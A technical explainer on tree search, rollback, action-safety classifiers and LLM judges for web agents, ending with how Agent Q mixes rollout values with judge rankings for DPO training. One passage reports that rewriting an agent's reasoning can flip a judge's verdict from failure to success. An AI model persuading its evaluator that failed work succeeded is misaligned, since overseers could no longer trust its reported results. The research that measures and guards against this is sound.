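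The method also did well on 129 live-site tasks from WebVoyager, where WebOperator scored 63.6% and AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, scored 48.8%. Only two of the tasks were on a booking site, and many of the rest were on reference and search sites. Dihan and colleagues warn that on sites that change a lot, the check may fail every time, leaving the agent to follow a single sequence of steps.

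### Letting the model decide when to go back

The agent in *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, EACL 2026) makes fewer returns to earlier pages. After every action, the model decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks from a list of all the earlier pages, and the browser opens that page's address. The agent can therefore undo several wrong steps at once.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with an agent that has no rollback mechanism beyond an ordinary back command, and with best-first search, on two sets of live-site tasks:

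| Model | Test | No rollback mechanism | Best-first search | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 100 sampled tasks | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

The gains are modest, and the smallest, 2.3 points, is well within the variation between runs. But WebRollback had the highest score in every row and switched pages less often than best-first search (with GPT-4o, 3.5 times per task against 7.0). Zhang and colleagues explain that a page on the right route may show no sign of success yet, so best-first search abandons it for one that looks better. The agent got stuck and had to recover in 19% of tasks without the rollback mechanism and 7% with it.

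Opening an old address is quick, but like the back button, it doesn't restore a half-completed form or cancel an order. Zhang and colleagues leave payments and emails to future work.

### Blocking risky actions

A separate classifier can check each action before the agent carries it out. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites to build one in *WebGuard*, and trained annotators labelled each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Typing a review is safe, adding an item to a basket is low-risk, and posting the review is high-risk. When the classifier flags an action, the agent pauses, and the user can approve, reject or change it.

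The general-purpose models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training on the dataset raised a 7-billion-parameter model's catch rate from 20% to 76%. Current models may do better, but Zheng and colleagues argue that even 95% would be too low, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

Search makes that error rate a bigger problem because the agent tries more actions. If a search proposes 20 high-risk actions and the classifier catches each with a probability of 95%, independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If the probability is 76%, about five get through on average. Asking the user to approve every flagged action is safer, but a search that interrupts the user 20 times isn't very useful. Even a perfect classifier would stop every rollout of a booking at the last click, before the agent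 could learn whether the booking would have succeeded.

### Practising on a copy

On a copy of a website, the agent can place any number of orders without making a real purchase. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used a GPT-5.2 coding agent to rebuild 149 real sites, including their databases, from screenshots. Each copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The coding agent also wrote scripts to reset each copy. For each task, a program checks the copy's final state and returns the outcome reward, so no language model needs to judge the attempt.

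The copies are imperfect. Human reviewers found that 90% of the sampled tasks could be completed, but that the checking programs gave the right result on only 76%. The most common cause of wrong results was a reset that filled the database with different random data. The researchers say they can detect and fix this by running the checking program again.

Chae and colleagues let two small models attempt tasks on 97 of the copies and trained each on its successful attempts. On WebArena-Lite, this raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 7.9% to 13.9%, or ten more tasks out of 165, and Llama-3.2-3B solved fifteen more. They didn't use tree search, so the result supports training on copies rather than searching them. But a site with a reset script can support reset-and-replay.

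Several other groups adopted copies in 2026. *CUA-Gym* (2026) uses mock applications for training because real sites have logins, rate limits and states that nobody can reproduce. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six detailed synthetic environments, including email and a marketplace, where agents can attempt irreversible tasks because the database resets between attempts. *MintAct* (2026) combines generated sites with recordings of real browsing sessions. The recordings give the same response every time but can't show a page that nobody visited during the recording.

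Agents can apply what they learn on copies of websites to live sites. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on reconstructed sites was competitive with leading open-source agents on live-web benchmarks. But the values from a search on a copy don't reflect ways the live site differs, such as a table that another diner has just taken or a payment page that the coding agent left out of the copy.

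### Searching in predicted pages

An agent can also search without acting on the real site, by having a language model predict what each action would do. In WebDreamer (Gu et al.), GPT-4o writes a short description of how the page would change after each proposed action. The model then scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the agent averages several scores per action. The agent performs only the action with the highest average in the browser.

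WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate on 233 VisualWebArena tasks from 17.6% to 23.6%. Tree search on the site itself reached 26.2%, or about six more tasks than WebDreamer, but took roughly four times as long. On live sites, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another 104. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions of what each action would do and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of the gain disappeared.

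Predictions worked best one step ahead. When the model predicted two or three steps ahead, it started to invent actions that the predicted page didn't offer, and every option began to look plausible. Predictions also can't supply facts that only the site has. The model can predict that clicking on a date will show a list of times, but not whether 7 p.m. will be on it.

*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search entirely on predicted pages to produce training data. One model proposed actions, a second wrote the next page, and GPT-4 scored the result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4,000 of the resulting action sequences scored 14.9% on WebArena-Lite. Including sequences where the agent takes a wrong turn and goes back raised the score from 6.0% to 9.7% before any other training.

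The rest of the improvement came from preliminary training in reading web pages. A model trained on 7,400 sequences from real interaction scored 11.2% without that preliminary training and also reached 14.9% with it. Training on predicted data therefore matched training on real data with about half as many examples. Gao and colleagues warn that errors accumulate over several predicted steps. If each predicted page were right 90% of the time, a five-step sequence would be entirely right only 59% of the time.

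### Less evidence from search, more weight on the judge

When rollouts are resource-intensive or unsafe, the agent can make only a few of them. In the earlier example, the two options at step 6 lead to success 50% and 40% of the time. With one rollout through each, there is a 30% chance that only the better option succeeds and a 20% chance that only the worse one does. In the remaining 50% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so there is no reason to prefer either.

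Agent Q combines the value from search with a value based on the model's ranking of its own possible actions. If the search values are tied, the ranking alone decides which action scores higher, even if the formula gives it no extra weight. WebSynthesis relies on model judgment even more. Every value in its search tree is GPT-4's assessment of a page that another model generated, and no website returns a 0 or a 1 during the search.

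The agent also has less evidence for some steps than for others. It can safely try different search terms or calendar dates many times, so it can collect plenty of rollouts for those steps if each one stops before the final click. But these rollouts end without a confirmed booking, so a judge has to decide whether they would have succeeded. For the final click itself, a cautious agent on a live site has no rollouts to compare and can use only the judge's assessment of whether to go ahead.

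## How a language model scores or ranks candidate steps

Suppose the policy proposes five actions on the booking page at step 6: set the party size to four, open the time menu, press the search button, scroll down, and go back to the list of restaurants. A judge can grade each action separately, pick the best one, compare them in pairs, or score them all together. The judging method affects how many model calls the agent makes and how a search can use the results.

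### Grading each option separately

Koh and colleagues use an absolute score. Their judge receives the user's request, the most recent screenshots, the actions so far, the current URL and any answer the agent has given. It writes out its reasoning, then outputs whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, whether it is on the right track. Success scores 1, a failure on the right track 0.5, and any other failure 0. Under the prompt's strict definition of success, an agent that has written a review but hasn't clicked the button to post it has failed.

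A single answer can take only three values (1 for "success", 0.5 for "on track" and 0 for "failure"), so many pages would get the same score. Koh and colleagues therefore sample 20 answers per page, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies, and average them. Suppose the judge answers "success" 20% of the time on some page, "on track" 50% and "failure" 30%. The average answer is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The mean of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.16 for five. In their test on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the search agent succeeded on 28.5% with one answer per page, 32.5% with five and 37.0% with 20.

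Averaging removes only random variation. If the judge consistently mistakes a page of search results for the product page, 20 samples will mostly repeat the mistake. When Koh and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's success check, the agent succeeded on 43.5% of the tasks. That check gives no credit for partial progress, so GPT-4o fell short as a judge at least partly because it had trouble recognising when a task was finished.

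The scale is also coarse, so a page one click from the end and a page ten clicks from it can both get 0.5. An average of 0.5 can mean either that every sample was "on track" or that half were "success" and half "failure".

A checklist gives a finer scale. In WebOperator, Dihan and colleagues have GPT-4o turn the request and the first page into a list of subgoals. For the booking, these might be the right restaurant, date, party size and time, and a completed reservation. For each proposed action, the judge labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The action's score is

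r = (1/L) · Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress) ],

where L is the number of items, the sum runs over the items, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each label. This gives a continuous score from one call, although the judge first writes a short assessment, so a repeated call may give a different score.

At step 6, the restaurant and date are already right, so each contributes 1. Suppose the judge evaluates setting the party size to four and assigns 80% to "Yes" and 20% to "In Progress" on the party-size item, and "No" to the last two items. This step scores (1 + 1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.58. If opening the time menu gets 90% "In Progress" on the time item and "No" on the other two unfinished items, that step scores (1 + 1 + 0.45)/5 = 0.49.

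Checklist scores measure how much of the checklist is complete, not the chance of success. An agent that has filled in every booking detail for a restaurant with no free tables will still score well. If the checklist leaves out the party size, booking for two instead of four won't lower the score.

WebOperator also adds up the scores of duplicate proposals. If two proposals for the same action score 0.4 each, it merges them into one action with a score of 0.8, which ranks above a different action with a score of 0.5. The final score therefore partly reflects how often the policy proposed the action.

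### Choosing among the options

Agent Q's judge ranks actions instead of scoring them. It receives the user's task and the K proposed actions, and picks the action that seems most useful. The software removes that action from the list and asks the judge to pick again from the rest, until every action is ranked. Ranking five actions takes four calls, because the last action needs no comparison. Putta and colleagues keep the judge frozen while they train the policy, and say that training the judge too would probably help it.

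In each call, the judge picks only the best remaining action, which is simpler than ranking all the actions at once. However, the software never revisits a choice, so if the judge picks the search button in the first round, setting the party size to four can rank second at best. The method always produces a complete order, even if the judge's choices are close to random.

Pairwise comparison can reveal that kind of inconsistency. In the prompt from *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents on changing sites, the judge chooses the better next step from two actions. The judge should prefer an action that advances the task, that the agent can carry out on the current page, and that reveals needed information or removes an obstacle. It should avoid irreversible or speculative actions unless the task requires them, and it may declare a tie only if neither action is clearly better.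 Checking whether 7 p.m. is free can win because the criteria include revealing information.

Comparing every pair of K actions takes K(K − 1)/2 calls, or ten for five actions. The software then ranks the actions by how many comparisons each won. The results may contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle suggests that the judge can't reliably tell the three apart, which ranking by removal would not reveal.

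A knockout tournament takes fewer calls. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a paper on judging written answers rather than web actions, describes a bracket in which the loser of each comparison drops out, so five candidates need four comparisons. The tournament produces a winner but not a full ranking, because the second-best action may have lost to the best one in the first round.

The paper also describes repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote. Suppose the judge picks the better of two actions 70% of the time. In a random bracket of five, the best action has to win two or three comparisons, so it wins the tournament about 43% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of five votes raises the judge's accuracy to 84% and the best action's chance of winning to about 65%. The tournament then takes 20 calls instead of four.

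Tang and colleagues have their judge score all the actions from one page together. For each action, the judge receives a screenshot of the result and a caption describing what changed. It returns a list of scores between −1 and 1. Each caption takes a separate call to the model, so scoring five actions takes six calls.

| Format | What the search gets | Calls for five actions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score for each page | Five scores | 5, or 100 sampled answers at 20 per page |
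| Checklist | Five scores | 5, plus one per task to write the list |
| One choice from the full list | A winner | 1 |
| Ranking by repeated removal | A full order | 4 |
| Knockout tournament | A winner | 4 |
| All pairs | A full order, plus any ties and cycles | 10 |
| Joint scoring | Five scores relative to one another | 1, plus five to write captions |

Over a 14-step booking, ranking five proposals on every page takes 56 calls by removal and 140 by comparing all pairs. A search that also explores other branches needs more calls.

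### Why comparisons are often steadier

A judge that grades actions in separate calls may be more lenient in one call than in the next. Tang and colleagues argue that language models use numerical scales inconsistently and that small changes to the prompt can shift the scores. When the judge compares two actions in the same call, it applies the same standard to both, which cancels out much of this variation.

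Suppose one action is truly worth 0.1 more than another. Each score has two independent, normally distributed errors: one specific to the action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one from how strict the judge is in that call, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the judge scores the actions in separate calls, the better one comes out ahead 62% of the time. If it scores them in the same call, both share the strictness error, and the better one comes out ahead 76% of the time. Scoring them together doesn't remove systematic preferences, though, such as a tendency to overrate search buttons.

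On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Agent Alpha's success rate fell from 64.3% to 58.0% when the judge scored each action independently.

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared several judging formats on agents that type commands into a terminal. A 9-billion-parameter model proposed eight commands at each step and judged them itself. It succeeded in 50.0% of runs with no judging, 51.0% when it picked one command from the full list, slightly more when it scored each command separately, and 54.8% when it compared all 28 pairs. The published percentages are consistent with 98 tasks run three times each, which would mean that comparing all pairs succeeded in about 11 more of the 294 runs than picking from the list. Chance could explain a gap of that size.

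The all-pairs judge generated about 126,000 tokens per run, roughly 200 times as many as the single-choice judge. Most of these were reasoning before each verdict. When Kang and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter model give its verdicts without reasoning first, its success rate rose, but the success rates of a smaller and a larger model fell.

The choice of judge mattered more than the format. The agent succeeded in 68.0% of runs when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a single choice from the same model's eight proposals. Kang and colleagues didn't test Agent Q's format, ranking by repeated removal, so their results don't show how it would compare.

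### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the five actions on one page have success chances of 66%, 65%, 64%, 63% and 62%, and those on another page have 66%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0%. A perfect judge would rank the actions from first to fifth on both pages, even though choosing the worst action instead of the best lowers the chance of success by 4 percentage points on the first page and 66 on the second.

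The top-ranked action also isn't necessarily good. Suppose the agent mistakenly left the party size at two and has moved on to the contact details. If all five proposals fill in fields or press buttons on that page, the booking will be wrong whichever one the agent takes. The judge still has to rank one of them first, unless the prompt lets it reject them all.

Ranks only compare actions on the same page, so a search can't use them to choose between different parts of the tree. The best action on one page may be worse than the fourth-best on another. Best-first search compares pages from different branches, so it needs scores on a common scale. Agent Q avoids this problem because its search uses the ranking only to decide which action to try first on a single page.

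Putta and colleagues interpret the ranking as evidence of an implicit value function, an internal estimate of each action's worth that the model uses to sort the actions. Even if they are right, many different sets of values would produce the same order, so any method that turns the ranks into Q-values, as Agent Q's training does, has to set the gaps between those values.

Ties and comparative scores can recover some of the missing information. Kang and colleagues' judge gives scores along with each preference, so a narrow win can count for less than a clear one. Agent Alpha instead prompts its judge to avoid identical scores unless the results are indistinguishable. This helps the search choose, but it can create differences that aren't real. For example, the judge has to favour either setting the party size first or opening the time menu first, even though the two are about equally good.

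Agent Alpha also uses its joint scores across the whole tree. The prompt gives fixed descriptions for the scores, such as 1 for completing or nearly completing the task, so they are more comparable than ranks. But a mediocre action may still get a higher score when the actions scored with it are bad.

### The order of the list and the agent's reasoning

A judge's choice can depend on the order of the options. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists this bias among those that carry over from judging text to judging agents' attempts, along with a preference for longer attempts even when the extra steps add nothing.

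The usual way to correct for position bias is to ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and treat conflicting answers as a tie. Suppose two actions are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the software always lists the same action first, that action wins 60% of the comparisons. With both orders, the verdicts conflict 52% of the time, and each action wins 24% of the time. This removes the bias, but comparing all pairs of five actions takes 20 calls instead of 10.

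The software can shuffle the candidate steps before each call to the judge. Reversing the order isn't enough for a list of five, which has 120 possible orders. Shuffling matters most if the list starts with the policy's most frequent proposals, because a judge that favours the top of the list would then reinforce what the policy already tends to do.

The agent's explanation of an action may also influence the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning, while leaving its actions and screenshots unchanged, could change a judge's verdict from failure to success.

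The systems differ in how they have the judge treat the agent's reasoning. WebOperator prompts the judge to assess both the agent's thought and its action. Agent Q's actions include the agent's written notes, so a click with a persuasive explanation could rank above a better click. Kang and colleagues hide the reasoning behind each candidate from the judge. Agent Alpha prompts the judge to rely on visible evidence and ignore claims of success that the screenshots don't support.

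Hiding the agent's reasoning also has a drawback, because a weak judge may need the explanation to understand the purpose of a command such as "click element 201". One option is to show the judge the element's label and the surrounding page, but not the agent's argument for clicking it.

### Judging before or after the click

Koh et al. and Tang et al. judge an action after the agent has carried it out, when the judge can see the resulting page. Agent Q, WebOperator and the terminal agents in *Mid-Harness* judge actions beforehand. If the action is to click on the 7 p.m. slot, a judge that sees the resulting page can check whether the slot was still available, while one that sees only the current page has to guess.

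Judging steps before the agent takes them saves it from trying every option and going back, but makes judging harder. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to review cases where a trained version of their small judge disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the cases that Terra classed as clear errors by the small judge, 67% concerned what a command would do or whether it would run.

In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), a model predicts the result of each action, as in WebDreamer, but the judge uses these predictions to compare the actions in pairs. Adding the predictions improved the judge's choices when the rest of its training was unchanged.

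### Critique as advice and critique as reward

A judge's written comments can also help the agent improve an action before taking it. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which introduced the checklist method that WebOperator uses, tests scoring and feedback separately. Its judge scores several proposed actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. In a separate experiment, the agent receives the judge's reasoning and checklist labels, without the score, and revises its action. It revises up to twice, as long as the score keeps rising, then takes the highest-scoring version.

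Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, use critique only as advice. Their critic is the same base model as the policy with a different prompt. It returns a diagnosis and a suggested action, which the agent then takes. To save calls, the agent consults the critic only when

H + 1[m < δ] > τ.

H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. The margin m is the difference in log-probability between the top two actions, and the second term equals 1 if m is below δ and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is higher when critique takes more compute.

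With probabilities of 40%, 38%, 10%, 7% and 5% for five actions, H is 0.81 and m is 0.05. If δ is 0.1, the total is 1.81, so the agent would ask for advice at any threshold below that. If the policy assigns 96% to one action and 1% to each of the others, the total is 0.14. The agent can therefore fail to ask for advice when its policy is confident but wrong. The rule also needs a list of the available actions, which the test environments supply but an ordinary web page doesn't. A web agent would have to use its own sampled proposals.

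On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this method raised the success rate from 24.6% to 78.3%. Park and colleagues also retrain the policy periodically on the actions from successful attempts, so the gain comes from both the advice and the retraining.

Bad advice from the critic has less effect in this system than a bad reward would, because attempts that fail are kept out of the training data. A poor suggestion can still get in if the attempt succeeds anyway. In Agent Q, by contrast, the policy can learn from a mistaken ranking even if no rollout supports it.

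## From rankings to training: mixing search values with the model's judgement

After a search, Agent Q has the judge's rank and an average rollout result for each action it tried on a page. Putta and colleagues combine the two into one value per action and use these values to choose the training pairs for DPO.

### One value from two sources

The combined value is

Q(h, a) = α · Q̃(h, a) + (1 − α) · Q̂(h, a).

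Q̃ is the average rollout result, and Q̂ is a value derived from the judge's ranking. The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only Q̂, to 1, which uses only Q̃.

The judge can catch mistakes that the rollout values don't reflect. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Putta and colleagues describe many cases where the agent meant to click a particular date or time but used the wrong element's number. The agent sometimes recovered later, so the bad click could get a good rollout value. A model reading the proposed action could easily mark it as a mistake.

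Suppose that after the seven rollouts for the booking page at step 6, the judge ranks opening the time menu first, setting the party size second and pressing the search button last. The paper gives no rule for turning ranks into numbers, so this example uses illustrative values of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Action | Rollouts (Q̃) | Judge (Q̂) | Q at α = 0.5 | Q at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set party size to four | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
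| Open the time menu | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Press the search button | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The software compares every pair of actions that the agent tried and keeps a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold, say 0.2. At α = 0.5, the party size and the time menu are 0.17 apart, so the software drops that pair. It still keeps the pairs that match each of them with the search button, which is the rejected action in both. At α = 0.25, the gap between the party size and the time menu grows to 0.33, so the software keeps that pair too, with the time menu as the preferred action even though it did worse in the rollouts.

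The time menu leads by 0.5 − 2α/3, so the judge reverses the ranking from the rollouts whenever α is below 0.75, and the reversed pair becomes a training example when α is below 0.45. This does little harm here because the order of the two actions hardly matters, but the arithmetic would be the same if the judge preferred a click that ruined the booking.

Both actions in a pair must have had at least one rollout, because an untried action starts with a Q̃ of zero and would otherwise look like one that had failed. But one rollout is enough, and the threshold is the same regardless of the number of rollouts. In the earlier example of two options that succeed 50% and 40% of the time, with one rollout through each and no judge, the worse option would be marked as preferred in 40% of the resulting pairs.

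The judge's weight also stays the same however many rollouts the agent makes. After 70 rollouts with the same success rates, the time menu would still lead the party size by 0.83 to 0.50 at α = 0.25. The judge's value could instead count as a single extra rollout. The two would then tie at 0.50 after seven rollouts, but after 70 the party size would lead by 0.50 to 0.35. The workshop version, as written, has a similar effect because it adds the judge's score to the sum of the rollout rewards before dividing by the number of visits.

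### Training on a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preferences without first training a separate reward model. Their starting point is a common training goal: earn a high reward r without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before training. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The policy that best meets this goal is

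π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( r(h, a)/β ) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(h, a) = β · log( π*(a|h) / π_ref(a|h) ) + β · log Z(h).

A trained policy therefore implies a reward for each action, which depends on how much more likely training has made it. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller prefers action a_w to action a_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Z(h) is the same for both actions, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

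L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log( π(a_w|h) / π_ref(a_w|h) ) − log( π(a_l|h) / π_ref(a_l|h) ).

Suppose training raises the preferred action's probability from 20% to 40% and lowers the rejected action's from 50% to 25%. Δ rises from 0 to 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Updates are larger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected action than for the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the loss without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

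Agent Q's loss also gives full weight to the notes the agent writes with each action, so training on a pair changes how the agent reasons about the page as well as what it clicks.

DPO can also compare whole attempts by adding up the log ratios over every step of a successful attempt and a failed one, but this brings back the credit assignment problem. In a step-level pair, both actions start from the same history, so the comparison covers only the choice on that page.

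Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that when they paired whole correct solutions to mathematics problems with whole incorrect ones, performance got worse as they added problems. Pairs built around a single critical step helped as much as an eightfold increase in the original training data. Their solutions had checkable answers, and they estimated each step's value from rollouts rather than from a model's judgement.

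### The replay buffer and the frozen judge

Standard DPO keeps the reference model in memory to compute π_ref, which takes about 140 extra gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. Agent Q avoids this with a replay buffer, which stores past attempts and the probability the model gave each action when generating it. DPO needs the reference probability only for the two actions in a pair, so the stored probabilities are enough.

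The buffer also made training more stable. Putta and colleagues first tried whole-attempt DPO on WebShop with fresh attempts in every round. The results improved somewhat but varied a lot, which they attribute to over-optimization. Training on data accumulated over time worked better, because the mix of examples changed more slowly.

Training on old data can fail, however, if the current policy often produces a bad response that rarely appears in that data. For example, a partly trained agent might start reopening the calendar after every step. If no stored attempt contains that habit, no pair will discourage it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this failure can occur in a simplified case with one prompt and a fixed list of responses, and that sampling from the latest policy avoids it in that case. So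 there is a trade-off between stability and coverage of the agent's current mistakes, and the right balance probably depends on how much the policy changes in each round.

The judge stays frozen while the policy changes, so its values remain comparable between early and late attempts, but it doesn't learn from rollouts that contradict it. The two versions of the Agent Q paper differ on which model is the judge. In the main version, the judge starts from the same base model as the policy. In the workshop version, the judge is Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while the WebShop policy is xLAM, which comes from a different base model. By the workshop version's account, Agent Q used a self-judge for OpenTable but not for WebShop.

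### The theorem behind the pairs

Putta and colleagues support their use of step-level pairs with a theorem adapted from Setlur and colleagues. Suppose that, on every page, the label prefers a_w to a_l with probability σ( Q(h, a_w) − Q(h, a_l) ). DPO then leads to the policy

π*(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) · exp( Q(h, a)/β ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to 1. The result follows from the formulas above, because labels drawn this way fit the Bradley–Terry model with Q in place of the reward, and so Q also replaces the reward in DPO's best policy. Setlur and colleagues instead use an action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the page where the action is taken. This doesn't change the outcome, because the same amount is subtracted for every action on the page.

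Suppose the three actions at step 6 were equally likely before training and β is 0.5. With values from the rollouts alone, the target policy would set the party size 48% of the time, open the time menu 34% and press the search button 18%. With the mixture at α = 0.25, those figures become 30%, 59% and 11%. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, so with the same mixture at β = 0.1, the agent would open the time menu 97% of the time.

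The theorem therefore shows that DPO reaches the policy that matches the values behind the labels, whatever they are. That policy is optimal for the task only if Q is the optimal value, meaning the chance of success if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. (Strictly, the optimal value also subtracts later penalties for moving away from the reference policy.)

Agent Q's values differ from this in two ways. First, the rollout average measures the chance of success under the current policy, not the best one. More rounds of search and training can narrow this gap, but the results in the workshop version come from a single round. Second, the ranking value is the judge's estimate, and more rollouts or rounds won't correct errors in that estimate while the judge stays frozen.

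Putta and colleagues allow for "an approximation" of the optimal value, so they don't claim theirs is exact. Setlur and colleagues show that the quality of the approximation matters, because their lower bound on the improvement from training shrinks as the estimates overstate the advantages of actions. In their example, the estimate counts a step as good if any one of many rollouts succeeds, so one lucky attempt can make a useless step look critical. A judge makes the same kind of error when it gives the top value to an action that usually fails.

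Putta and colleagues also apply the theorem from mathematics to the web with little explanation. Adding a line to a written solution always produces the same next state, but the same click on OpenTable can lead to different pages at different times. They say they modified the original theorem to account for this, but their proof is one sentence that refers to earlier work. *From r to Q∗* (2024), one of the works cited there, shows that DPO can treat a language model's probabilities as encoding optimal values for some reward. This supports the general approach, but the reward is still the one implied by the labels.

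### Hard labels instead of probabilities

Agent Q's labels also differ from those in the theorem, which are drawn at random with probabilities given by σ of the gap in Q-values. Agent Q always prefers the action with the higher Q-value if the gap exceeds the threshold, and otherwise forms no pair. Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. Labels drawn as the theorem requires would therefore rank a certain failure above a certain success 27% of the time. With values from rollouts alone, they would prefer the party size to the time menu 54% of the time.

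This discards the size of the gap. Pairs with gaps of 0.21 and 0.9 get the same label, and a pair with a gap of 0.19 has no effect.

The labels also no longer determine how far the policy should move. With the theorem's labels and β = 0.5, training would raise the odds of setting the party size rather than opening the time menu by a factor of 1.4, and the labels favouring the time menu would counteract any further increase. If every label favours the same action, the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, and only the amount of training limits the change. Azar and colleagues identified this problem in 2023. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarizes their finding that, with deterministic preferences, DPO ignores the penalty for leaving the reference policy and overfits. Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity-mapping Preference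 Optimization, uses the loss (Δ − 1/(2β))², which gives Δ a finite target.

Multiplying all the Q-values by a large constant makes the theorem's labels nearly certain, and its target policy then puts almost all its probability on the action with the highest value. Hard labels also push the policy towards a single action, so even a small error about which action is best can cause a large change in behaviour.

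There are practical reasons to use these pairs anyway. Each pair takes many browser actions to collect, and reversing a quarter of the clearest ones would waste data. Noise can also make labels disagree across the dataset, which weakens the preference the model learns. If the party size wins on 60% of similar booking pages and the time menu on 40%, the trained policy will probably prefer the party size only slightly. This helps only when the errors in the rollouts are random. If a judge makes the same mistake on every page, its labels all agree, and the training method treats them as strong evidence.

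Xie and colleagues, who worked on mathematics and commonsense questions, soften the labels directly. At each level of the tree, they pair the action that has the highest value with the one that has the lowest. They then train as if the label had a chance

ε = N_l / (N_w + N_l)

of being the wrong way round, where N_w and N_l are the numbers of visits to the preferred and rejected actions. In the booking example, the party size and the search button each have two visits, so ε is 0.5 and the pair has no preferred direction. The time menu has three visits, so a pair that prefers it to the search button has an ε of 0.4. The method makes more sense in a larger search, where good actions accumulate many more visits than bad ones.

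Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, put the size of the gap back into the loss for web agents. They merge identical pages from different attempts into a tree and score each action on its format, its effect on the page, its progress towards the goal and whether it leads to a loop. Their loss multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

|r_w − r_l| / s,

where r_w and r_l are the two actions' rewards and s is the standard deviation of the rewards on that page.

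On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real sites, this method succeeded on 38.4% and ordinary DPO on 34.0%. On 50 shopping tasks, the figures were 78.6% and 72.1%. DPO also used step labels from the tree, so the comparison mainly tests the weighting. The gains are about 13 tasks on Online-Mind2Web and three on the shopping set, and chance could explain either.

With this formula, if the agent tried exactly two actions on a page, the weight is always 2, whatever the size of the gap, because the standard deviation is half the gap. The weighting can separate large gaps from small ones on the same page, but it does much less to identify which pages matter most. It also leaves the labels hard, so a heavily weighted pair moves the policy faster but still gives it no stopping point.

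### Settings that the papers leave out

Putta and colleagues don't give values for α, the threshold, β or the exploration constant c_exp. The main version also omits K, the number of proposed actions, though the workshop version gives 3 and 5 for two WebShop experiments. They don't explain in either version how they convert a rank into a number.

These settings interact. Suppose the K ranked actions get evenly spaced values from 1 down to 0, so neighbours differ by 1/(K − 1). If two neighbours have the same rollout value, their combined values differ by (1 − α)/(K − 1). At α = 0.5, this difference is 0.25 for three actions and 0.125 for five. With a threshold of 0.2, the judge's ranking alone would create a training pair from these neighbours when there are three actions, but not when there are five. A different conversion, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, would put the largest gap between the judge's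 first and second choices.

It is also unclear how the search uses the ranking. The ranking may only decide the order in which the agent tries new actions, or the combined value may replace the rollout average in the UCB1 formula. In the booking example with α = 0.25, using the combined value would raise the time menu's UCB1 score to 1.53, above the party size's 1.31, so the agent would try the time menu next instead of the party size. The judge would then influence which actions get evidence as well as how the software labels them.

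The workshop version describes the threshold in two ways. Its text requires the preferred action's value to exceed a minimum, while its algorithm requires a minimum gap between the two actions' values. At α = 0.5, a minimum value of 0.2 would allow the party size and the time menu to form a pair, but the gap rule excludes them.

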